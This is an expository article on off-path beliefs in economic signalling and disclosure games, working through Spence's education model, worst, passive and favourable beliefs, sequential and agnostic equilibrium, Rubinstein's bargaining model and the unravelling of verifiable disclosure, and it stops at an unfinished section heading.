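# Off-path beliefs and the worst-belief assumption in signalling and matching

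## What is an off-path belief, and why does it matter?

In game theory, a signalling game is a model of two parties, one of whom knows something that the other would like to know. The informed party moves first, and the other draws a conclusion from the move and responds. The usual example is a job applicant with a degree and an employer who sets a wage. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour where neither party could do better by acting differently. A full description of an equilibrium has to cover even the moves that nobody makes, because people avoid those moves on account of the response they expect, and that response depends on what the other party would conclude. What the uninformed party would believe after a move that has probability zero in the equilibrium is called an off-path belief.

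Equilibrium play gives no evidence for or against an off-path belief, so the modeller has a good deal of freedom in choosing it. A common choice is to assume the worst, that whoever makes the unexpected move is the least desirable type. This choice can determine whether a proposed equilibrium is actually an equilibrium.

### The game, and Spence's numbers

Kreps and Sobel's (1994) survey of the field, *Signalling*, describes a canonical signalling game. A sender has a *type*, a private characteristic that the receiver cannot see. The receiver starts from a *prior*, the probability of each type before any move. The sender chooses a *signal*, the receiver observes it and picks a *response*, and the game ends. Both payoffs can depend on the type, the signal and the response. Examples include used-car sellers who offer warranties, insurance customers who accept a large deductible because they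 are low risks, and plaintiffs with strong cases who demand high settlements. Kreps and Sobel also list deer that grow extra-large antlers. With only two types, low (L) and high (H), the prior is a single number λ, the probability that the sender is the high type.

The education example and its numbers come from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A worker's productivity is 1 if she is the low type and 2 if she is the high type. She can acquire any amount of education m at a cost of m divided by her productivity, which is m for the low type and m/2 for the high type. Education does not affect her productivity. Employers see m but not productivity, and they pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect. If μ(m) is the probability they assign to the high type after seeing m, the wage is 1 + μ(m). The worker's payoff is her wage minus the cost of her education.

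Kreps and Sobel use competition to explain why an employer would pay a worker's whole expected product. Two identical bidders with the same information push the wage up to what they think the worker is worth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, gets the same wage from a single receiver, "the labor market", whose payoff is minus the squared gap between wage and productivity.

Education can separate the types only because it costs them different amounts. Spence pointed out that if it cost both types the same, everyone would face the same trade-off and invest in the same way. The low type needs a wage rise of at least 0.8 before she will add 0.8 units of education, while 0.4 is enough for the high type. This property, that a given increase in the signal costs the high type less than the low type, is called *single crossing*. The name comes from a graph in which each curve joins the combinations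 of education and wage that one type finds equally good. The low type's curves are steeper, so a curve of one type crosses a curve of the other at most once. Whenever the low type would accept more education in return for a higher wage, the high type strictly prefers to do so, so the high type never chooses less education than the low type in any equilibrium.

### What an equilibrium requires

The standard solution concept is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It consists of a choice of education for each type, and a wage and a belief for every level of education, including the levels nobody chooses. Write σ(m | H) and σ(m | L) for the probabilities with which the two types choose m. Then:

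- any m that a type chooses with positive probability maximises her wage minus her cost, w(m) − m/2 for the high type and w(m) − m for the low type;
- employers pay w(m) = 1 + μ(m) at every m;
- beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, that is, μ(m) = λσ(m | H) / [λσ(m | H) + (1 − λ)σ(m | L)] whenever the denominator is positive.

The requirement that wages match beliefs at *every* m already rules out many Nash equilibria. Nash equilibrium, the older and weaker concept, restricts the receiver's response only to signals that somebody sends. With λ = 0.4, both types could acquire 1.2 units of education in a Nash equilibrium because employers would pay nothing to anyone with a different amount. The low type would net 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, more than the zero she would get with no education. But any worker produces at least 1, so no belief could justify paying less. Kreps and Sobel liken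 such responses to a threat to blow up the world. Without them, the receiver can still do what Kreps and Sobel call threatening "with beliefs". An employer who is certain that a worker is the low type pays her 1, which is the right wage given that belief.

Economists sort the equilibria by how much the signal reveals. In a *separating* equilibrium, the types choose different signals. For example, the low type might take no education and earn 1, while the high type takes one unit, earns a wage of 2 and nets 1.5. The low type wouldn't gain by copying the high type, because it would net 2 − 1 = 1, the same as it earns without education. In a *pooling* equilibrium, both types choose the same signal, so employers learn nothing from it and pay a wage of 1 + λ.

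In a *hybrid* equilibrium, which Wolitzky calls semi-separating, types overlap through randomisation. With λ = 0.4, suppose the high type always takes 0.5 units, while the low type takes 0.5 units with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes none. Half the workers with 0.5 units are then high types, since high types make up 0.4 of the population and low types with 0.5 units make up another 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The wage at 0.5 units is therefore 1.5. The low type nets 1 either way, so she is willing to randomise.

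### Dividing by zero

Now let both types take no education, and let an employer meet a worker with 0.8 units. Neither type chooses 0.8, so Bayes' rule gives

μ(0.8) = (0.4 × 0) / (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, makes the same point with a firm whose rival always enters its market. If one day the rival stays out, the firm has seen something impossible, and its theory of the rival's behaviour is no help in interpreting it.

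Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows the modeller to set the employer's off-path belief to any probability from 0 to 1. As Rasmusen stresses, the modeller specifies players' beliefs, just as he specifies the prior, and players do not choose their beliefs for profit.

Spence noticed this gap before economists began treating market signalling as a formal game in the 1980s. He thought of equilibrium as the resting point of a feedback loop. Employers hire based on their beliefs, then learn how productive the workers are and revise those beliefs. In equilibrium, the new data give them no reason to revise. There are no data for levels of education that nobody acquires, so Spence wrote that beliefs about those levels are confirmed in a "somewhat degenerate, but perfectly acceptable, sense". He thought the phenomenon mattered well beyond his example. If an employer's beliefs drive a group of people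 out of a market, the employer never gets the experience that would correct them.

### One signal, three readings

If λ is still 0.4 and no one gets any education, the wage is 1.4 and each type nets 1.4. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what employers would believe about the worker with 0.8 units of education.

| Employers' belief after 0.8 units | Wage | Low type would net | High type would net |
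|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly low | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| High with probability 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Certainly high | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If employers take 0.8 as a sign of the low type, nobody deviates to it. If they take it as a sign of the high type, the high type would earn 1.6 instead of 1.4 by deviating, so she deviates and the equilibrium fails. The productivities, costs and prior are the same in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in how employers interpret a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium.

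The high type nets 1 + μ − 0.4 by deviating, which exceeds 1.4 once μ is above 0.8. Pooling therefore survives any belief μ up to 0.8, twice the prior. Certainty that the worker is low is a much harsher belief than is needed to deter this deviation. The size of the signal also matters. Spence showed that the no-education equilibrium survives even if employers treat education as proof of high productivity, provided they do so only above twice the share of low types, here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units. At exactly 1.2 units the high type would net 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, the same as she gets without education.

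The rows of the table correspond to rules that a modeller can apply to every unused signal.

The *worst belief* is the off-path belief that gives the deviator the lowest payoff. Here it is certainty that she is the low type, which is worst for both types because both want a higher wage. (Where types disagree about which responses they like, there may be no single belief that is worst for all of them.) Worst beliefs are also called pessimistic, sceptical or punishing beliefs and, confusingly, "optimistic conjectures" in the bargaining literature. Bikhchandani (1992), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information*, observes that such conjectures by the uninformed player support most of the many equilibria in these models. They are optimistic because the uninformed player takes any deviation as a sign that the opponent is weak, which favours that player and hurts the deviator.

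The *passive belief* stays equal to the prior after an unexpected signal. Rasmusen calls it "passive conjectures". In work on suppliers who contract secretly with several firms, "passive beliefs" has a related but different meaning, namely that a firm that receives an unexpected offer still assumes its rivals received the usual ones.

The *favourable belief* is certainty that the deviator is the high type.

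Passive beliefs, which stick to the prior after an unexpected move, can deter a deviation just as effectively as the worst belief. In Rasmusen's PhD admissions game, nine in ten potential applicants would hate studying economics and one in ten would love it. The university's payoff is −10 from admitting a hater and 20 from admitting a lover, and a rejected applicant loses 1. Suppose nobody is expected to apply. If an application arrives and the university holds passive beliefs, its expected payoff from admitting the applicant is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −7. It therefore rejects her, so even those who would love economics do better not to apply.

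In other cases, passive and worst beliefs lead to different outcomes. Suppose both of Spence's types take 0.3 units of education, so that the low type nets 1.1 and the high type 1.25. If employers believe that a worker with no education is the low type, she gets 1, so both types keep taking the education even though employers learn nothing from it. If employers keep to the prior, she gets 1.4, and both types choose no education. Spence used the worst belief to show that a job requirement can persist without serving any function.

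### Mistakes at different rates

A stricter definition of equilibrium might rule out the worst belief. The best-known candidate is *sequential equilibrium*, which Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed in *Sequential Equilibria*. It tests beliefs by supposing that players make small mistakes, or trembles, so that every possible move has at least some tiny probability. Bayes' rule then applies everywhere, because no move has probability zero. An off-path belief is *consistent* if it is the limit of the beliefs calculated this way for some sequence of trembles that become rarer and rarer as behaviour approaches the proposed equilibrium.

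Try this on the worker with 0.8 units. Let low types acquire 0.8 units by mistake with probability ε, and high types with probability ε². The employer's belief is

μ(0.8) = 0.4ε² / (0.4ε² + 0.6ε) = 0.4ε / (0.4ε + 0.6).

This probability is 0.0625 at ε = 0.1 and about 0.007 at ε = 0.01, and it goes to zero as ε does. Both types' mistakes disappear, but the high type's disappear so much faster that an employer who sees 0.8 units is almost sure the worker is a low type, so the worst belief is consistent. The same construction works for all the unused levels at once.

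Other error rates give other beliefs. If both types err equally often, the belief stays at 0.4, the passive belief. If their error rates are swapped, it goes to 1. George Mailath's textbook *Modeling Strategic Behavior* (2023) makes the general point that a suitable ratio of mistakes can produce any limiting belief. The no-education equilibrium survives a deviation to 0.8 as long as high types err no more than six times as often as low types.

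So in a simple signalling game, consistency rules out no off-path beliefs, as Kreps and Sobel note. In longer games, though, it prevents players from "signaling what they don't know", as *Modeling Strategic Behavior* puts it. A player who doesn't know the sender's type cannot change others' beliefs about that type by her own move. Kreps and Wilson's definition of consistency covers only finite games, but education here can take any value. One can restrict education to a finite grid, say tenths of a unit up to some maximum, or use the perfect Bayesian conditions directly, as most applied work does.

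The definition of equilibrium can permit a belief without giving a reason to hold it. Rasmusen discusses an equilibrium in which potential entrants stay out of a market because the incumbent would assume that an entrant is weak. This belief amounts to saying that weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong firms, and he sees no justification for that. His alternative, in *Signalling* (Rasmusen 2005), is to include such mistakes in the rules of the game. In an education model, for example, one worker in a thousand gets her education free, whatever her ability. Some workers are then educated in every equilibrium, so Bayes' rule applies to them. If all other workers stay uneducated, the employer's belief about an educated worker's ability is the prior. To justify the worst belief this way, the modeller would have to explain why such accidents happen almost exclusively to low types,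 which is sometimes possible.

The same problem arises in matching markets, where workers and firms pair off. The unexpected move in these markets is a joint proposal by a worker and a firm to leave their current partners for each other. The firm has to infer the worker's type from her willingness to move, but if no such move ever occurs in the existing market, Bayes' rule again does not determine what the firm should believe.

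## What does assuming the worst belief do to the set of equilibria?

In games like Spence's, assuming the worst about anyone who makes an unexpected move rules out no equilibrium outcome, even though it settles a belief that perfect Bayesian equilibrium leaves open. Any outcome that some off-path belief can support is also an equilibrium outcome under the worst belief. An *outcome* here means the signals that the types choose and the responses they get, leaving aside what would happen after signals that nobody sends.

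### Swapping in the worst belief

The result requires all types to rank beliefs the same way, so that at every signal a single belief is worst for everyone. The education game meets this condition because both types want the higher wage, whatever their costs.

Take any perfect Bayesian equilibrium. After each unused signal, replace the receiver's belief with the worst one, and replace the receiver's response with the best response to that belief. The new version is still an equilibrium, and it has the same outcome:

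- The types choose the same signals as before, so Bayes' rule gives the same beliefs after those signals and the receiver responds in the same way. Each type's payoff stays the same, and so does what she would get by copying another type.
- After an unused signal, the receiver responds optimally to the new belief. Bayes' rule doesn't apply there, so it cannot conflict with that belief.
- A deviation to an unused signal now pays each type at most what it paid before. It wasn't worth making then, so it isn't worth making now.

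The worst belief therefore supports every equilibrium outcome and doesn't by itself narrow the set. Requiring sequential equilibrium doesn't narrow it either, because every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a signalling game is also sequential, as *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes.

The assumption does offer a quick test of whether a proposed outcome is an equilibrium under some beliefs, because a modeller needs to check only the worst belief. If a type would still deviate, no other belief can make the outcome an equilibrium. Pooling at 1.2 units with λ = 0.4, the Nash equilibrium described earlier, fails the test because the low type would rather take no education and earn 1.

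Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, proves a version of the result under the name "worst-off-path-punishment". In Lou's game, a sender runs experiments in private and can hide later results but cannot fake any. After an unexpected message, the receiver adopts the belief that is worst for the sender among those the evidence allows. Lou uses the same replacement argument to show that imposing this rule doesn't change the set of equilibrium outcomes.

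The proof requires the sender's payoff to depend only on what the receiver does. In Lou's example, an assistant professor values a small pay rise at 1 and a big one at 6/5, whether his research is good or bad. The dean can therefore choose the harshest justifiable response without knowing which kind of professor he is. The result also holds under a weaker condition. In the education game, the two types value a given wage and education level differently, but they only need to agree on which beliefs are bad for them.

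### Every equilibrium of the education game

Under the worst belief, a worker who chooses an amount of education that neither type uses earns 1, so she nets at most 1 by deviating. She can always net at least 1 by taking no education. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium exactly when each type nets at least 1 and neither would rather copy a signal that the other uses.

In a separating equilibrium, employers recognise the low type and pay her 1, so she takes no education. The high type takes m units and earns 2. The low type won't copy her if m is at least 1 (1 ≥ 2 − m), and the high type won't give up education if m is at most 2 (2 − m/2 ≥ 1). Any m from 1 to 2 therefore works, whatever the prior.

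In a pooling equilibrium, both types take m units and earn 1 + λ. The low type nets 1 + λ − m, which is at least 1 only if m is at most λ. The high type would accept m up to 2λ, so the low type's limit binds, and pooling is possible at any m from 0 to λ.

Rasmusen uses the same method to find the ranges in a model where productivity is 2 or 5.5, half the workers are of each type, and s units of education cost 8s divided by productivity. Education ranges from 0 to 7/16 in the pooling equilibria, and the high type's education ranges from 7/8 to 77/32 in the separating equilibria.

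In the remaining equilibria, which are hybrid, the types can share at most one level of education, because no wage difference would leave both types indifferent between two levels. The low type is indifferent if the wage rises by the full difference in education, and the high type if it rises by half that difference.

Suppose the low type randomises between the high type's level m and some other level. The other level gives her away, so it must be zero, where she nets 1. She must then net 1 at m as well, which means 1 + μ(m) − m = 1, or μ(m) = m. If she takes m with probability q, Bayes' rule gives

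μ(m) = λ / [λ + (1 − λ)q].

The value of m falls from 1 to λ as q rises from 0 to 1, so m can lie anywhere strictly between λ and 1. Solving for q gives q = λ(1 − m) / [(1 − λ)m]. With λ = 0.4 and m = 0.5, q is 2/3, which gives the hybrid described earlier. As m falls towards λ, q approaches 1 and the equilibrium turns into pooling at λ. As m rises towards 1, q approaches 0 and the equilibrium turns into separation with one unit.

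The high type can randomise instead. Let the low type always take m, while the high type takes m with probability r and otherwise takes a larger amount n, which earns her 2. Employers' belief at m is now

μ(m) = λr / (λr + 1 − λ),

which is below λ. The high type is indifferent if 1 + μ(m) − m/2 = 2 − n/2, so n = m + 2(1 − μ(m)). The low type nets at least 1 if m is no more than μ(m). She never wants to copy n, because the extra education costs her twice what it costs the high type, who is only just willing to take it. For example, let λ = 0.4, m = 0 and r = 1/2. Then μ(0) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and n = 1.5. The high type nets 1.25 either way. The low type also nets 1.25, and she would get only 0.5 by taking 1.5 units.

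Both types can also randomise in the same equilibrium. The low type is then indifferent only if m = μ(m), and the high type only if n = 2 − μ(m). For example, with λ = 0.4, half the high types might take 0.5 units and half 1.5, while a third of the low types take 0.5 and the rest take none. Workers with 0.5 units are then equally likely to be high or low, and they earn 1.5.

With λ = 0.4, the high type might take any amount from 0 to 2 units in equilibrium, so the model rules out only amounts above 2. The range is 0 to 0.4 under pooling, 0.4 to 1 when the low type randomises, and 1 to 2 under separation.

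### Passive and favourable beliefs

The passive belief leaves only one of these equilibria, in which neither type takes any education. Under this belief, a worker with an unused level of education earns 1 + λ. An equilibrium uses at most three levels, so there are unused levels arbitrarily close to zero. Either type can net almost 1 + λ by choosing one of them, so each type must net at least 1 + λ in equilibrium. But wages equal expected productivity, so they average 1 + λ across all workers. The average payoff is 1 + λ minus the average cost of education, which can reach 1 + λ only if that cost is zero.

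Separation breaks down in a rather odd way. If λ = 0.4, a low type with no education earns 1, but she could raise her wage to 1.4 by going to school for an afternoon, because no type chooses that amount of education in equilibrium.

No equilibrium exists if employers hold the favourable belief at every unused level of education. A worker who chose a tiny unused amount would earn 2, so each type would have to net at least 2 in equilibrium, but the average wage is only 1 + λ. Spence could combine favourable beliefs with pooling at zero because he applied them only above a threshold.

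| Belief after an unused signal | Separating | Pooling | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst: certainly low | High type takes 1 to 2 | Both take 0 to λ | All of those above |
| Passive: high with probability λ | None | Both take 0 | None |
| Favourable: certainly high | None | None | None |

The results in the two lower rows require education to be continuous, or at least some low level of it to go unused. In one of Rasmusen's examples, workers can choose only 0 or 1 unit, and the separating equilibrium uses both. Because no signal is unused, this equilibrium survives under every rule.

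When education is continuous, even beliefs far more pessimistic than the passive belief can destroy separation. Suppose employers give any worker with an unused amount of education a 1% chance of being the high type. The low type could then take 0.005 units, earn 1.01 and net 1.005, which is more than the 1 she gets with none. Separation at one unit requires μ(m) ≤ m at every unused level m below 1. The employer can give a worker with 0.1 units up to a 10% chance of being the high type, but must be nearly certain that a worker with almost no education is the low type.

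Lin and Tan (2025), in *Cursed Job Market Signaling*, study a rule that ranges from the worst belief to the passive one and find that separation lasts much longer. They model "cursed" players, who partly neglect how others' behaviour depends on what they know, and measure this neglect by a number χ between 0 and 1. After any signal, the employer gives each type a probability of at least χ times its prior, so the worst belief is available at χ = 0 and the employer always keeps to the prior at χ = 1.

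In the running example with λ = 0.4 and χ = 0.5, an employer who sees an unexpected education level gives the worker at least a 20% chance of being the high type. The high type's education under separation ranges from 0.5 to 1 instead of 1 to 2, and education under pooling ranges from 0 to 0.2 instead of 0 to 0.4. Lin and Tan show that a separating equilibrium exists for every χ below 1, while at χ = 1 both types take no education.

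Separation survives in their model because cursed employers also misread the signals workers actually send. They give a worker with no education a 20% chance of being the high type too, so she gains nothing by getting a tiny amount of education. Separation failed in the 1% example because employers were more generous to a worker who surprised them than to one who did what they expected of a low type.

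### When types disagree about the worst belief

The replacement argument fails if the types fear different conclusions. For example, a card player wants her opponent to think her hand is weak when it is strong, and strong when it is weak. Suppose the two types are equally likely and her payoff is the probability he puts on the wrong type. If both types sit still, he learns nothing and each type gets 0.5.

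She could also tap the table, which would lower her payoff by 0.2. Let μ be the probability that he would then give to a strong hand. Tapping would give her 1 − μ − 0.2 with a strong hand and μ − 0.2 with a weak one. Neither is more than 0.5 when μ is between 0.3 and 0.7, so sitting still is an equilibrium with any belief in that range, including the passive belief. If he took tapping as proof of either hand, however, she would tap when she had the other and get 0.8.

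The proof fails where it claims that the new belief makes a deviation no more attractive to anyone. Moving the opponent's belief from 0.5 to 0 makes tapping worse for the player if she has a weak hand but better if she has a strong one. The opponent can't tailor his belief to her hand because he doesn't know it. Rasmusen recommends first testing a proposed pooling equilibrium with extreme beliefs. That test can settle whether the equilibrium exists when types agree about which belief is worst, but here both extremes would wrongly suggest that there is no pooling equilibrium.

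The same thing can happen when the uncertainty is about who deviated. Milchtaich's *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2023) discusses an example from Kreps and Ramey in which player 2 moves after either player 1 or player 3 and doesn't know which. In equilibrium, players 1 and 3 both quit before player 2 gets a turn. If player 2 does get a turn, the response that supports this equilibrium is optimal only if player 2 gives each possible order of play a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A player 2 who was certain who had deviated would respond differently.

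### Some belief or every belief

So far, an outcome has counted as an equilibrium if *some* off-path belief supports it. Milchtaich objects that this lets a modeller choose beliefs much as players choose strategies, but without having to justify them. People usually think of an equilibrium as a self-sustaining convention, but a belief about a move that nobody makes is not a convention, and nothing in the equilibrium enforces it.

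Milchtaich's alternative, *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, requires a set of strategies to be a sequential equilibrium with *every* consistent belief. Only the simplest explanations of an unexpected move need testing. In a two-type signalling game where each type sends a single signal, the simplest explanations are that either the low type deviated or the high type did. A response that is best in both cases is also best for any mixture of the two.

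This standard is very hard to meet. Milchtaich points out that no pooling equilibrium of the two-type education model meets it, since an employer might always take an unused level of education as a sign of high productivity. The running example has no agnostic equilibrium, because education is continuous and some level always goes unused. No single wage at that level is right both for an employer who is certain that the worker's productivity is low and for one who is certain that it is high. Rasmusen's two-level separating equilibrium meets the standard because it uses both levels. Rasmusen calls much the same requirement "complete robustness" and finds that it rules out pooling in the PhD admissions game.

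Agnostic equilibria can fail to exist even when there is no doubt about what will happen. In one of Milchtaich's games, player 1 can leave at once with more than he could get by staying, so he will obviously leave. If he stayed, player 2's best reply would depend on which of two moves he made, so no single reply is best under both beliefs about his move. Milchtaich therefore allows a solution to leave some responses open. In this game, the solution has player 1 leave and does not specify player 2's reply.

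The weaker version can still narrow the equilibria to a single payoff. Suppose a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow box. A seller knows which, and a buyer may open only one. The seller names a price for the information, and the buyer can pay it or guess. Any price from 0 to 50 cents can be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If the buyer expects a price of 20 cents, for example, he can take any other price as proof that the dollar is in the blue box, refuse to pay and open that box. But this would be a mistake if the dollar were in the yellow box, so his response isn't best under every belief. Milchtaich shows that under the weaker version the seller's only possible payoff is 50 cents. The passive belief gives the same answer, since a buyer who still thinks the boxes equally likely would pay anything up to 50 cents.

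Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information*, take a middle course between "some" and "every" by selecting the behaviour that the largest set of beliefs supports. In an experiment on contracts between firms at different stages of production, this criterion predicted play better than the other selection criteria they considered. In the running example with λ = 0.4, their idea favours pooling at zero over pooling at 0.4. Pooling at zero survives as long as μ(m) is at most 0.4 + m/2. Pooling at 0.4 allows less optimism at every education level unused in both equilibria, and it requires employers to be certain that a worker with no education is the low type.

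### Rubinstein's bargainers

Ariel Rubinstein treated the choice of off-path beliefs as a subject in its own right in two 1985 papers on bargaining. In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and player 1 doesn't know which of two types player 2 is. The stated aim of *Choice of Conjectures in a Bargaining Game with Incomplete Information* is to show that the outcome depends on how players draw inferences off the equilibrium path, as well as on the rules and the players' preferences.

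A numerical example of his model shows how much this can matter. Two players are dividing a dollar. For each round of delay, player 1 loses 10 cents, while player 2 loses 30 cents if she is weak and 5 cents if she is strong. Player 1 would get the whole dollar if he knew she was weak, but only 5 cents if he knew she was strong. He thinks there is a 30% chance that she is weak.

If player 1 treats any unexpected move by player 2 as proof that she is weak, and never changes his mind afterwards, then any opening demand from 10 to 95 cents can be an equilibrium, and both types accept it at once. Even the strong type accepts a demand for 95 cents, because if she refused, player 1 would take her for weak and insist on 90 cents in the next round. She would then keep 10 cents but lose 5 to the delay, leaving her with the same 5 cents she gets by accepting.

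Rubinstein's alternative is to ask which type would gain from the unexpected offer. Suppose player 1 demands 50 cents and player 2 replies by offering him 30. If he accepts, the weak type nets 70 − 30 = 40 cents, less than the 50 she has just turned down, while the strong type nets 65. Player 1 should therefore conclude that she is strong. If both types would gain from an offer, it doesn't make him think she is more likely to be strong. With these inferences, player 1 gets just 5 cents, whichever type he faces. Rubinstein's main theorem is that, in a restricted class of sequential equilibria, the equilibrium is typically unique and depends on player 1's initial belief. Bikhchandani later required off-path beliefs to be monotonic in the same model, which excluded the equilibria that rest on optimistic conjectures.

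In longer games, many theorists assume that a receiver who has ruled out the low type cannot return to the worst belief after a later surprise. This assumption, called "never dissuaded once convinced", limits how harshly the receiver can punish a deviation, whereas consistency does not in a one-shot signalling game. For example, if a few weeks at college convince employers for good that a student is able, she has no reason to finish the degree.

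Starkov (2020) notes in *Only Time Will Tell* that models without the assumption can have full and immediate separation, because the sender risks losing her good reputation if she deviates. Starkov keeps the assumption and studies a sender who acts repeatedly and cannot commit to future actions. Costly signalling then happens only through attrition, in which the lowest type randomises between imitating the other types and revealing itself.

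## When does the worst belief leave only one outcome?

The worst belief supports every outcome that any other belief can support, so it cannot by itself leave only one. If a modeller looks only at separating equilibria, a range of outcomes remains when there are two types, but only one remains when there is a continuum. If the informed party can prove what she claims, the worst belief leaves only one outcome without this restriction.

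### The lowest type has nothing to lose

In every separating equilibrium of the education game, the low type takes no education and earns 1. This is her *full-information action*, the one she would choose if employers could see her type. She takes it whatever the off-path belief is, because employers can't believe her type is lower than it is.

The high type can separate herself by taking anywhere from 1 to 2 units of education. If she took less than 1 unit, the low type would net more than 1 by copying her, so 1 unit is the least that separates them. This is the *least-cost separating outcome*, also called the Riley outcome. The prior doesn't enter the calculation, so her education costs her 0.5 whether high types are 1% or 99% of workers.

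Selecting the separating equilibrium with the smallest signal requires a further assumption, because the worst belief also supports equilibria with larger signals. Suppose the high type takes 1.6 units and nets 1.2. She would net 1.4 with 1.2 units if employers still recognised her, but under the worst belief they would take her for a low type, so she stays at 1.6. To rule out such equilibria, a modeller needs a reason to reject the worst belief for signals above one unit, which tests such as D1 are meant to provide.

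With more types, the same construction applies one type at a time, from the lowest up. A middle type with productivity 1.5, for whom m units cost m/1.5, needs 0.5 units to deter the low type from imitating her. This leaves her with 1.5 − 0.5/1.5, or about 1.17. The high type now has to deter the middle type as well, which takes 1.25 units instead of 1.

### A starting condition for a differential equation

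Now let productivity ω take any value from 1 to 2, with education still costing m/ω. In a separating equilibrium, each type ω has her own education level X(ω). If she takes the level meant for type ω̂, employers believe she is ω̂ and she nets

ω̂ − X(ω̂)/ω.

Telling the truth has to be her best choice, so the derivative of her payoff with respect to ω̂ must be zero at ω̂ = ω. This gives 1 − X′(ω)/ω = 0, or X′(ω) = ω. The solutions are the parallel curves X(ω) = ω²/2 + C, one for each constant C, and on each curve no type gains by copying another.

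The lowest type picks out the curve. She earns 1 in any separating equilibrium and would earn at least 1 with no education, so X(1) = 0. That makes C equal to −1/2 and

X(ω) = (ω² − 1)/2.

With a continuum of types, the top type takes 1.5 units, 50% more than she needs when there are only two types. This is also the only separating outcome, so there is no need to select the one with the least signalling. With two types, the high type can take more than she needs and still separate, but in a continuum, a type who took noticeably more than those just below her would rather copy them.

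For a general payoff V(ω, ω̂, x), where x is the signal, the equation is X′ = −V₂/V₃. Here V₂ is the sender's gain from a slightly better belief and V₃ is her gain from a slightly larger signal, both evaluated at ω̂ = ω. The derivation assumes that X is differentiable. Mailath (1987), in *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types*, proved that X must be differentiable if either a monotonicity condition similar to single crossing holds or the sender's initial value is fixed. Mailath describes the second condition as "implied by sequentiality in many games".

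*Incentive Compatibility and Differentiability* (Mailath and von Thadden, 2013) explains the reason for that phrase. Suppose that every type wants to seem higher and that the lowest type is not taking her full-information action. If some other type takes that action, the lowest type gains by copying it, because she gets the action she prefers and a better reputation, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. If no type takes it, she gains by switching to it, provided the receiver responds with a best reply to *some* belief. Only this second case requires more than Nash equilibrium, to exclude responses like the wage of zero in the first section.

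Mailath's original theorem did not cover payoffs that are linear in the signal, as in the education game. Mailath and von Thadden extended it to such payoffs when the signal has a bounded range. One of their applications is DeMarzo and Duffie's model of a firm that sells a security whose value only the firm knows. The firm needs cash, so with full information it would sell the whole issue. A firm with the worst security still does so, while firms with better ones signal by holding some back. If the firm values the security's payoff at half what the market does, the equation gives a fraction sold of (ω₁/ω)², where ω is the security's value and ω₁ is the lowest possible value. A firm whose security is worth twice the minimum therefore sells a quarter of it.

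Pooling is still possible. If productivities are spread evenly from 1 to 2, the average is 1.5, and under the worst belief all workers can take the same amount of education, as long as it is no more than 0.5 units.

### When workers can prove their type

If evidence replaces education as the signal, each worker holds a certificate that proves her productivity and cannot be forged. She can show it at no cost or stay silent. A worker who shows it earns her productivity, which is 1 or 2. A silent worker earns 1 + π, where π is the probability employers assign to her being the high type.

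If both types disclose, silence is off the equilibrium path and Bayes' rule does not determine π. But the low type gets 1 by disclosing and would get 1 + π by staying silent, so she discloses only if π is zero.

Pooling on silence fails for a different reason. Silent workers would all earn 1 + λ, but the high type can show her certificate and earn 2. In the education game, employers could discourage her by treating an unexpected signal as a bad sign, but they can't treat the certificate that way because it proves her type.

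The remaining possibilities also fail. The high type would stay silent only if silence also paid 2, which requires that low types never stay silent. But then a low type would give up her wage of 1 and stay silent to earn 2. The high type therefore always discloses. The low type may disclose or stay silent, but she earns 1 either way, so wages are the same in every equilibrium.

With many types, the argument applies to the highest types first and then to lower ones in turn, a process economists call *unravelling*. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would rather disclose. Those still silent then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until only the student with exactly 2.0 has no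 reason to disclose.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes that might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Grossman proves the general case by supposing that sellers of two different qualities make the same statement. Buyers would then pay something between the two values, so the better seller would earn more by stating his quality exactly.

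Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. In this model the disclosure law adds nothing, even when the seller is a monopolist whom buyers deal with only once. Buyers can work out what silence means from the seller's incentives alone, whereas Spence's employers learned what education meant by hiring people and seeing how productive they were.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. Since the buyer's estimates are never too low and must be right on average, they are always right, so the salesman conceals nothing relevant in *any* sequential equilibrium. There is also a Nash equilibrium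 in which the buyer ignores all reports and orders a fixed quantity, but it requires him to ignore even conclusive evidence.

Milgrom also notes that the buyer's conjecture about a vague report must be the least favourable one the report allows. If quality could always be worse, there is no least favourable conjecture, and the game has no sequential equilibrium.

The result requires the buyer to know that the salesman has the data and to be able to check a claim like "I have told you everything". Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst he has heard. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker who is strategically sophisticated and knows the parties'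 interests may not need competition between informed parties to learn the facts, and that such competition is not generally enough for one who is naive or poorly informed.

### Which type to blame for a vague statement

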